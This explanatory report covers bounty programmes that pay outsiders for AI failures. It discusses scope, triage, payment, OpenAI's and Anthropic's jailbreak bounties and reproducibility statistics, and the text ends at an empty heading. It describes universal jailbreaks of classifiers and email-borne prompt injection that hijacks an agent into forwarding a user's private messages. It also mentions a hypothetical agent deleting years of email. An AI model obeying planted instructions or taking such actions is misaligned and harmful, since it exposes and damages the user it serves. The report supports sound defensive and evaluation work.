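# Bounties for finding AI failures, building hard tests and reporting harm: how they are designed and how they go wrong

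## What outsiders are paid for and how a bounty runs

A bounty is an open offer of money to people outside an organisation for a specified kind of result. Software companies use bounties to find security holes in their products, and AI developers, evaluators and public bodies have adopted the method. The *sponsor* offers the money and decides what qualifies. A *contributor* is an outsider who submits work in the hope of payment. A *finding* is a submission that the sponsor accepts as valid.

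Sponsors buy demonstrated failures of a model, difficult test items, and evidence that a system already in use is doing harm. A typical model failure is a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give output its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across many forbidden requests. A test item might be a number theory problem that current models get wrong, which a mathematician submits with an *answer key*, the answer the test will count as correct. The item loses its value if there is *leakage*, meaning that test material reaches a model's developer or training data before or while the test is in use. An example of a bounty for evidence of harm is Twitter's offer of money in July 2021 to researchers who could identify bias in its image-cropping algorithm (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021, *Filling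 gaps in trustworthy development of AI*).

Each kind of submission needs a different check. Someone can check a jailbreak by running the model again. Checking a test item requires someone to solve the problem independently, and checking a claim of harm may require the sponsor to gather data about the people the system has affected.

### How the idea reached AI

Software vendors and the outside researchers who probed their products once had an antagonistic relationship, according to Avin and colleagues. It improved when vendors began paying bounties for bug reports and researchers gave them time to make repairs before going public. In an appendix of research questions, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked whether AI vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits, and whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay where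 the vendor would not or could not, as with open-source machine-learning frameworks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", because people unconnected with a developer had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems and report them. It also warned of perverse incentives, giving the example of a poorly specified bounty that draws talented people into the wrong work. This is a mild case, because it assumes honest contributors and leaves out those who fabricate reports. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened programmes that cover AI systems, but developers have taken up the 2020 proposal only in part. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many programmes concentrate on conventional security holes and exclude bias, fairness and misinformation.

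### A submission from scope to disclosure

Suppose a developer offers money for jailbreaks of its new model, and a contributor finds an input that gets the model to write a recipe for an explosive.

Before she began, the developer had published a scope, which listed the models and kinds of failure that count and what each can earn. A sponsor may run its programme alone, as Google does, or hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to take in reports, check them and process payments. When a platform is involved, the sponsor sets the scope and the amounts, while the platform sets the rules on who may take part and which submissions reach the sponsor, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). Scopes can be detailed. Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its reward programme, according to Longpre and colleagues,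 and it sends complaints about content to separate channels.

The contributor then writes her report. Bugcrowd's *Reporting a Bug* requires, among other things, a summary title, the affected target and a category from the platform's classification. The category suggests a severity but doesn't guarantee it. Reports of AI failures need more detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the contributor reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and her location, yet most forms collect only the model's name.

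*Triage* is the first check of whether a submission is in scope, real, new and serious. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, a platform analyst explains that every report to a programme HackerOne manages goes through a triage team, which removes reports that are invalid, duplicate or need no action. A *duplicate* is a submission that a programme's rules treat as the same finding as an earlier one. It normally earns nothing, since sponsors pay for the first valid report. The checklist in Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) puts scope and duplicates first, then reproducing the contributor's steps, then category and impact. That order saves work because a triager can dismiss an out-of-scope report without running anything. A triager who cannot reproduce the failure can ask for more information. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report awaiting that information closes automatically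 after 30 days, without lowering the contributor's reputation score.

A report that survives triage goes to the sponsor, whose staff review it again. The software company GitLab instructs its staff to "trust but verify" the platform's work, then score the severity and open a repair ticket (GitLab, *HackerOne Process*). Severity largely determines the price. Bugcrowd ranks findings from P1 (critical), which earns the most, to P5 (informational), which earns nothing. It suggests a market rate for the finding, which the sponsor can change. Google publishes only a maximum for each type of bug. Its reviewers set the actual sum, with bonuses and penalties for such things as the quality of the report (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

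Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* tells sponsors to reward a submission once they have accepted it as a valid issue that needs a fix, so the contributor doesn't have to wait for the fix itself. A sponsor can also choose *payment in stages*, releasing part of the reward each time the work passes a check.

Repair comes next, and on HackerOne the contributor can retest the fix. If the failure persists, the report may go back to its earlier status. The last step is disclosure. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual norm in software security, the finder tells the vendor first and allows time for a fix before telling the public. Other terms are possible. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reproduces a list of design options from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, that includes delayed full disclosure and non-disclosure. Many machine-learning researchers have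 instead followed what *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) calls a "zero notification paradigm", publishing without warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. A sponsor that recruits from both communities cannot assume that contributors share its expectations about disclosure, so it has to write the terms down.

### Who bears the risk of finding nothing

If the contributor had searched for a month without success, the sponsor would have owed her nothing. Wang and colleagues note that no explicit or implicit contract covers a bounty hunter's time, and that hourly earnings depend partly on luck. Other ways of paying for the same work shift this risk away from the worker.

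| Arrangement | What the sponsor pays for | Who bears the risk of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Each finding, at a posted rate | The contributor |
| Prize contest | The best entries by a deadline | Entrants who do not win; also the sponsor, if it must award the prize however weak the entries |
| Grant | A plan of work, usually in advance | The sponsor |
| Contract | Hours of work or an agreed deliverable | The sponsor, if it pays by the hour; the contractor, if payment depends on a result |
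| Paid red teaming | The time of chosen testers who take the part of an attacker | The sponsor |

Red teaming and bounties can produce the same jailbreaks, but the sponsor picks a red team's members and pays them even if they fail to break the model.

A model by the economists Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, which Oyama and colleagues extend, separates the parts of a bounty hunter's gamble. For a serious bug, the expected gain is

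K × P × (p + r) − ½cα²

where K is the probability that the bug exists at all, P the probability that this contributor reaches it first, p the bounty and r the value of the reputation that comes with it. The last term is the cost of searching, which rises with the square of her effort α, and c sets how expensive that effort is. She can therefore lose in two ways that have nothing to do with her diligence. There may be no bug, or someone else, including a criminal, may get to it before her.

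A bounty shifts the cost of failed searches from the sponsor to the contributors, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose K is one half, P is one fifth and the bounty is $10,000, and ignore reputation. The expected reward is $1,000, or $25 an hour for a 40-hour search, but nine in ten contributors would earn nothing. A sponsor that instead hired testers at $25 an hour, with the same one-in-ten chance of success, would also spend $10,000 per finding on average, but it would pay the testers for their failed searches too.

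### Where AI departs from software

A flawed conventional program will usually fail in the same way whenever it receives the same input. A language model commonly draws its output partly at random, so an input that worked for the contributor may not work for the triager. They can measure the *reproduction rate*, the fraction of repeated runs, under stated conditions, in which the failure occurs. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that users expect machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may not lead to a change in the code, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth knowing about. They make an exception for failures so grave that a single occurrence counts.

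Repair is also harder to define. A programmer can often close a software hole by changing particular lines of code, but Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI, and Brundage and colleagues gave part of an answer in 2020 when they recommended paying in some cases for failures that have no ready fix, because accurate documentation is useful to users anyway. The later stages of the life cycle still fit AI badly. HackerOne treats a vulnerability as resolved when nobody can reproduce it anymore. If retraining cuts a jailbreak's reproduction rate from one run in two to one in a thousand, it is unclear whether the developer has resolved it. Most consumer models also run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, with no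 visible version number, so a contributor may be unable to show afterwards that the old failure existed.

The biggest difference is in what counts as a failure. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, covers weaknesses that can be exploited to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A recruitment model can mark down women without doing any of that. They therefore propose the broader term "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. On its own, this definition would reward developers for vague documentation, which is one reason to want the fuller documentation and independent dispute panel they also propose. Longpre and colleagues go further and count conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable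 effects. They concede that any such line involves normative choices about acceptable AI behaviour. In a bounty, those choices affect who gets paid, and the party paying usually makes them. Cattell and colleagues warn that contributors may send reports that look damning but reveal no flaw, and that vendors may reject valid reports on statistical grounds that no outsider can verify.

### Cheap to claim, costly to check

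A contributor can write a claim in minutes, or in seconds with a language model, but the sponsor must pay someone to check whether it is true. Wang and colleagues report that most submissions to Google's programmes do not lead to a bug for a product team to handle. The *valid share*, the fraction of all submissions that turn out to be findings, determines how much checking each finding requires. If one check takes c hours and the valid share is v, each finding takes c/v hours of checking. At half an hour per report, that is 2.5 hours per finding when the valid share is one in five, and 25 hours when it is one in fifty.

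The model by Gal-Or and colleagues counted only successful discoveries, so it left out the vendor's cost of handling bad reports. Oyama and colleagues add a triage cost that grows with contributors' total effort. Platforms have tried to discourage bad reports by penalizing the people who send them. HackerOne adds 7 points to a contributor's reputation for a resolved report, and subtracts 5 for one with no valid, reproducible issue and 10 for spam. These penalties can deter only people who care about keeping their account in good standing.

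Claims that take little effort to make are not always lies. A *contrived failure* is model behaviour that really occurred, but only because the contributor built the situation to produce it. An *invented failure* never occurred, whether the report is a deliberate forgery or a machine-written error. Rerunning the input will often confirm a contrived failure, so the triager has to study the set-up to find the problem. If ten runs show nothing, the failure may be invented, or it may be genuine but have a low reproduction rate.

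## What counts as a finding worth paying for

A contributor can report a real, easily reproduced failure and earn nothing because it falls outside the programme's scope, which is the set of failures the sponsor has offered to pay for. The scope can be very narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product, the desktop version of the coding tool Codex, so a jailbreak that worked only on the ChatGPT website would not have qualified. A submission is *valid* if the failure is real, in scope and harmful enough to pass the sponsor's threshold. *Severity* is the sponsor's estimate of how much harm a valid failure could do and how likely that harm is. In the early rules of its security bounty, OpenAI took its starting estimate from Bugcrowd's classification and promised to tell contributors why if it lowered that estimate.

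### Security flaws, safety flaws and content-policy breaches

OpenAI (2025) defines a *security flaw* in its products as one that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, much like the definition in the public vulnerability catalogue. A *safety flaw* is a failure that lets a product cause material harm without anyone breaking into it. A *content-policy breach* is output that the developer's rules forbid, with no sign that it leads to harm. OpenAI (2026) gives as examples rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine.

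An AI agent that reads and sends email for its user can fail in several ways. A vulnerability that lets a stranger log in to the user's account is a security flaw. If the user asks the agent to tidy her inbox and it deletes ten years of emails, that is a safety flaw. If she gets it to draft an obscene reply, that is a content-policy breach.

Suppose a stranger's email takes control of a user's AI agent, which then forwards her private messages to him. She has lost confidentiality, so the case fits the definition of a security flaw, but the agent followed instructions from the wrong person and no conventional software flaw was involved. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an outcome-oriented view, in which a leak of sensitive data is a vulnerability regardless of how it happened. OpenAI lists such hijackings under its safety bounty if they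 work at least half the time, and its staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes. The choice matters to the contributor because the safety bounty's maximum payment is far lower.

### What AI companies accept

Few AI companies have written down where they draw these lines. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from the market-analysis firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where websites list a security contact. They found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a paid bounty, and about 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

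The researchers divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently labelled the same random sample of 100 units. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then counted how often the policies placed each kind of failure in or out of scope.

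| Kind of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept failures that resemble conventional security holes but disagree about failures involving what a model says. However, only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaking, and three of those accepted reports of it. Most companies in the industry have not stated a position.

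Eight companies justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour. Five cited poor reproducibility, and four cited low risk. Only two said they could not patch the problem, although OpenAI has stressed this reason most.

Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same pay scale as for conventional vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the 33 offered more for an AI vulnerability than its top reward for a conventional one.

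Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these vendors. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, so the bounties leave out much of what the public complains about. Part of this mismatch may come from the incident database, since journalists and users can report an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model.

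### OpenAI: from no model output to selected harms

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). Its early rules excluded the content of prompts and responses, so it did not pay for jailbreaks, hallucinations or malicious code that a model wrote on request. OpenAI argued that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form, without payment. The rules made an exception for output with a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope, and OpenAI said it might reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases.

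The security reward grew first. In OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company raised the maximum to $100,000. A year later, in March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not amount to security vulnerabilities. It covers the following:

- **Agents.** Besides hijackings by outsiders, OpenAI accepts cases in which its agents perform disallowed actions on its own website at scale, and other agent behaviour that could plausibly cause material harm.
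- **Proprietary information.** This includes model output that reveals confidential information related to reasoning.
- **Accounts and platform.** Ways to evade a ban or get past controls on automated use belong here. Access to data or features beyond a user's permissions goes to the security bounty.

Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI judges flaws outside the listed categories case by case, looking for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 it assumed that model failures as a group had no discrete fix, but it now lets a contributor show that a particular failure has one.

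At its launch, the safety bounty paid at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That amount was only for severe, consistently reproducible issues submitted with clear recommendations for dealing with them. The maximum for security flaws was about 13 times as high, and OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, with bonuses on top. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the $172,000 figure is an illustration of the new scale, not a sum OpenAI has paid. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500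 to $51,577.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, but only through private programs. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to obtain answers to ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to obtain them with several jailbreaks. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer but added the condition that the jailbreak must not trigger moderation. The GPT-5.5 campaign of April 2026 kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five.

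In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into a continuing private programme, limited to GPT-5.6 after 27 July, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. That is more than six times the safety bounty's maximum reward at launch, for a kind of failure that the public programme excludes. OpenAI did not report whether anyone had won the earlier rewards when it announced the increase, so outsiders cannot tell whether it raised the reward because attacks had succeeded or because they had not.

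### Anthropic: paying for universal jailbreaks

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for novel universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. It was already running an invitation-only bounty programme for safety problems in its released models. The company explained in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that a universal jailbreak could give consistent access to dangerous help in fields such as weapons and cybersecurity. It would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions, but someone still has to judge whether each answer is detailed enough to matter.

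*Constitutional classifiers* are filters that screen what users send to a model and what it returns. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written principles about allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions past a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

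A public challenge followed from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed all eight, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it relied on being given parts of an answer and had to be changed substantially for some questions. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic also paid the two entrants who had not won the advertised prizes, which brought the total to $55,000.

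In the next private round, which ran until 18 May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (March 2026) lets contributors submit at any time and earn up to $35,000. It now covers only biological threats, and payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, as judged by an internal rubric. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its current safeguards, but they may not discuss a jailbreak publicly without permission, even after it has been fixed.

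### What an unclaimed reward shows

If nobody collects a reward, the system may be strong, or too few people may have looked. The hours of searching help to separate these explanations. Suppose that contributors find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λT)

If testers found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, a search of 3,000 hours would find none only about 5% of the time. The prototype test is therefore fairly good evidence against higher rates but weak evidence against lower ones. At an average of one per 3,000 hours, more than a third of such tests would still find none. The February challenge is compatible with that lower rate, since contributors found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. However, the two tests were not identical, and assuming a steady rate is a simplification.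 All four successes in February came in the last two days, which suggests that people learned as they went, so an attacker with more time might do better than the average implies.

Anthropic has since tested a second generation of classifiers for more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak. The prototype was tested for longer without one being found. On its own, the new result rules out, with the same confidence, only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours of testing. Anthropic acknowledges that no system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

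An unclaimed reward also shows only that nobody met the sponsor's definition. In the prototype test, a contributor who got detailed answers to nine questions out of ten would have counted as having failed. If Anthropic had paid only for clearly universal jailbreaks in February, three of the four entrants who got detailed answers to all eight questions would have received nothing. Instructions for making a chemical weapon would be just as useful to an attacker whether they came from one jailbreak or several.

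Grading errors can also leave a reward unclaimed. In February the automated grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that a second grading run would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the work of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

Test conditions can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in real use. Participants in February could learn from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the test, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the filters. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Nobody could claim a jailbreak bounty against a filter that blocked every request, so an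 unclaimed bounty means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

### The case for excluding jailbreaks

OpenAI originally argued that bounties should pay for flaws the developer can fix, and that a single jailbreak has no discrete fix. If both claims are true, paying for single jailbreaks wastes money.

Anthropic's practice conflicts with the premise that bounties should pay only for fixable flaws. Its programme's stated aims include continuously assessing its safeguards and testing whether its monitoring notices attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much effort a universal jailbreak takes, whether or not it can fix the one a contributor found. OpenAI appears to accept this, since the predefined set of questions in its private campaigns also measures how well its safeguards hold. This reason for paying does not extend to narrow jailbreaks,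 because developers already know they exist and learn little about their defences from another one.

Whether a developer can fix a jailbreak depends partly on where the safeguard sits. A developer that relies on the model's own refusals may have to retrain the model. Anthropic can instead retrain a separate classifier, and says it can rapidly adapt the principles behind the training data to cover new attacks. Its later work shows that larger repairs take longer. After adversarial testing exposed two broad categories of attack, Anthropic redesigned the classifiers to judge each answer together with the request that produced it. The change cut successful attempts by more than half but increased the computation required by 50%, and Anthropic had to redesign the system further to reduce the total overhead to about 1%. OpenAI was therefore right that safety failures can require substantial research,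 but individual reports are still useful because a developer can use them to work out which categories of attack its defences miss.

Some failures in a model's own behaviour can be fixed quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the OpenAI model that rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's misuse tests when its separate biological filters were switched off. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. An updated variant refused every request in the test. This is only a partial counterexample, because the early variant rarely refused to begin with, whereas a jailbreak defeats refusals that normally work.

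Google also excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session, a reason Piao and colleagues quote. This is persuasive when a user has coaxed a model into insulting him, but it fails when he wants help with a pathogen, because the people he endangers are outside the conversation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices have become more alike on this point. Both now offer their jailbreak rewards privately, for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, while OpenAI's public safety bounty still doesn't pay users for getting a model to insult them.

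## When a random failure counts as reproducible

A sponsor will usually want to see a failure happen again before paying for it. Because a model's output is partly random, this may take several tries, and the result is a reproduction rate instead of a yes or no. If the failure occurs in k of n runs, k/n is only an estimate of p, the true rate over an unlimited number of runs. With few runs, k/n can be far from p, so a contributor can gain or lose a reward by chance.

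### An occurrence, a repeat and a variation

A contributor might report that the hijacked agent forwards its user's private messages to a stranger. The sponsor may want to know whether this happened even once, whether it happens again under the same conditions, and whether it still happens after a minor change, such as rewording the user's request. A complete log can show that it happened, even if it never happens again. Identical reruns give the reproduction rate. Reruns with small variations show whether the failure could reach ordinary users, who won't all type the same words as the contributor.

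Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use *consistency* for repeatable behaviour under identical conditions and *robustness* for stable performance when conditions change. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p can be read as the agent's failure rate. The score is 1 if the agent always or never fails and 0 if it fails half the time. An agent that fails in 7% of runs scores 0.74. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, so sponsors shouldn't treat consistency as a measure of safety.

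A failure that recurs in every identical rerun may still depend on one phrase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Other failures recur across different tasks and settings. In a test described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and British colleagues developed hijacking attacks on some user tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. The target was a 2024 model, but a sponsor can still use the method to test variations.

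Sponsors don't always test variations of a submission's prompts. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reran contributors' submissions in packaged computing environments but did not vary the prompts.

### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero didn't remove the variation. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers group requests can still change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

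Small differences can grow over a long task. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

An average score can stay steady across runs while individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one configuration in which the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. A bounty report is about a single case, so this variation doesn't average out. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, so a triager who ran the task once could have seen either score.

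### What a report must fix

A triager can only repeat the contributor's conditions if the report records them.

| What to record | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and means of access | A developer may offer several versions of a model through different products |
| System prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) and full user input | Small changes in wording can change the rate |
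| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning level | One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests solved 31% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20% at zero |
| Tools and the software that connects them to the model | Another solved 64% of tasks with one such program and 35% with another |
| Starting files, accounts and permissions | An agent can leak or delete only what it can reach |
| Full log of every run, including runs without the failure | The rate depends on the number of runs as well as the number of failures |
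| Scoring rule | Two people may count the same log differently |

Asking for all this may discourage people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that reporting forms had from seven fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53. Their own system requires six and leaves the rest optional. For agents, software can automatically record most of the information in the table, so a sponsor could supply a logging tool instead of a longer form.

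The contributor should also save whatever the agent produced. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Identical runs produced programs whose scores differed by 0.01 to 0.04, but rerunning a saved program gave the same score to within about 0.0002. If an agent writes a dangerous program once in fifty runs, a sponsor can examine the saved program without waiting for the agent to write another.

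### When the model or the grader changes

Even a carefully documented failure can stop being reproducible. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to run and didn't record the choice. The build, the server load and the routing of requests can change at any time. So even if a contributor writes down everything she can see, the triager may be testing a different system a week later.

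The triager will struggle to tell whether a different failure rate is due to an update or to chance. Suppose the contributor saw 12 failures in 20 runs and the triager sees 6 in 20. Even if the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that distinguishing two methods of improving an agent takes between 2 and 181 runs of each, depending on the benchmark and the size of the gap.

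A sponsor can avoid much of this trouble by keeping an unchanged copy of the model for triage until it has decided every open report. If that is too expensive, it can judge each report by the version in use on the day of submission and check its own records of the contributor's session. Without either step, a contributor could lose the reward for a real failure because the model was silently updated after she reported it.

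Graders cause a different kind of error. A *grader*, human or automated, decides whether each run contains the failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR the share of harmless runs that it wrongly counts as failures. Take a failure with a true rate of 55%. If the contributor's grader catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs, she will measure about 57%. A stricter grader that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% will measure about 46%. Under a rule that requires 50%, the failure passes with her grader and fails with the sponsor's, although the agent behaved identically. Extra runs won't settle the matter, because they only make each grader's biased figure more precise.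 The sponsor has to publish its scoring rule, with examples of borderline cases, before anyone submits.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

When OpenAI announced that an agent hijacking must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time", it did not say how many runs it would make, who would grade them or how much the user's task could vary between runs.

The number of runs matters a great deal near the threshold. If runs are independent and each has probability p of showing the failure, the chance that at least half of n runs show it is

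P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from n/2 (rounded up) to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

| True rate | Chance of passing in 5 runs | In 20 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 68% | 87% | 98% |

With five runs, the sponsor would accept nearly a third of failures that occur 40% of the time and reject nearly a third of those that occur 60% of the time. A small even number of runs also favours the contributor, because a tie counts as a pass. With four runs, a failure that occurs 40% of the time would pass in 52% of cases.

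A hundred runs distinguish a 40% failure rate from a 60% one well, but a failure with a true rate of exactly 50% satisfies OpenAI's condition and would still miss the threshold almost half the time. The sponsor could leave a margin by requiring only 7 failures in 20 runs. A failure with a true rate of 50% would then pass 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 40% would pass 75% of the time. The sponsor has to choose whether it would rather reject some failures that qualify or accept some that don't, and contributors need to know the choice before they spend weeks on an attack.

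A high threshold has practical advantages. If a failure occurs in 50% of runs, a triager has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs. If the developer's fix works, a short retest will probably show the difference. The sponsor also avoids paying for every odd action that an agent takes once and never repeats.

However, an attacker can succeed with an attack that works less than 50% of the time. If an email hijacks an agent one time in ten and each attempt is independent, sending it 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one success. The attacker could also send it to thousands of people. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI also warns against ignoring an attack with a low success rate if it would steal a large amount of data. OpenAI's threshold measures how reliable an attack is against one person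 on one attempt, which may be a poor guide to the harm it could do in a mass mailing.

### Submitting the best batch

A contributor can make a failure look more frequent without forging any logs. Suppose the true failure rate is 40%, and she makes ten batches of five runs but submits only the batch with the most failures, withholding the other 45 runs. There is about a 98% chance that the submitted batch will show a failure rate of at least 50%, and on average it will show 73%.

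She can get a similar result by choosing when to stop. If she keeps repeating the test for the same 40% failure until it has appeared in at least half of her runs, she has an 80% chance of eventually reaching that point. She has a 40% chance of stopping after the first run. In the other 60% of cases, she has a two-in-three chance of reaching half later, which adds another 40 percentage points.

Contributors may keep only the clearest demonstration of a failure without meaning to deceive anyone, because doing so feels natural. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the best run after seeing the results distorts the reported figure. It also describes an evaluation tool its author built, which gave scores to three decimal places in an experiment with no repeated runs.

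Researchers also report the best of many attempts under names that sound like ordinary rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response to each. An attack that works in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. A sponsor that asks for a "success rate" without defining an attempt could receive either kind of figure.

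The sponsor can correct for selection by making fresh runs and counting only those. The contributor's choice of batch cannot affect them, so their rate is 40% on average. With 20 fresh runs, the failure has a 24% chance of passing, and with 100, a 3% chance. The contributor's runs still help the sponsor decide which failures are worth testing.

The sponsor must fix the number of fresh runs in advance. Otherwise it has an incentive to stop while the failure rate is low and avoid paying the reward. Publishing the number and giving the contributor the logs would let her check that the sponsor kept to it.

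### Rare but grave failures

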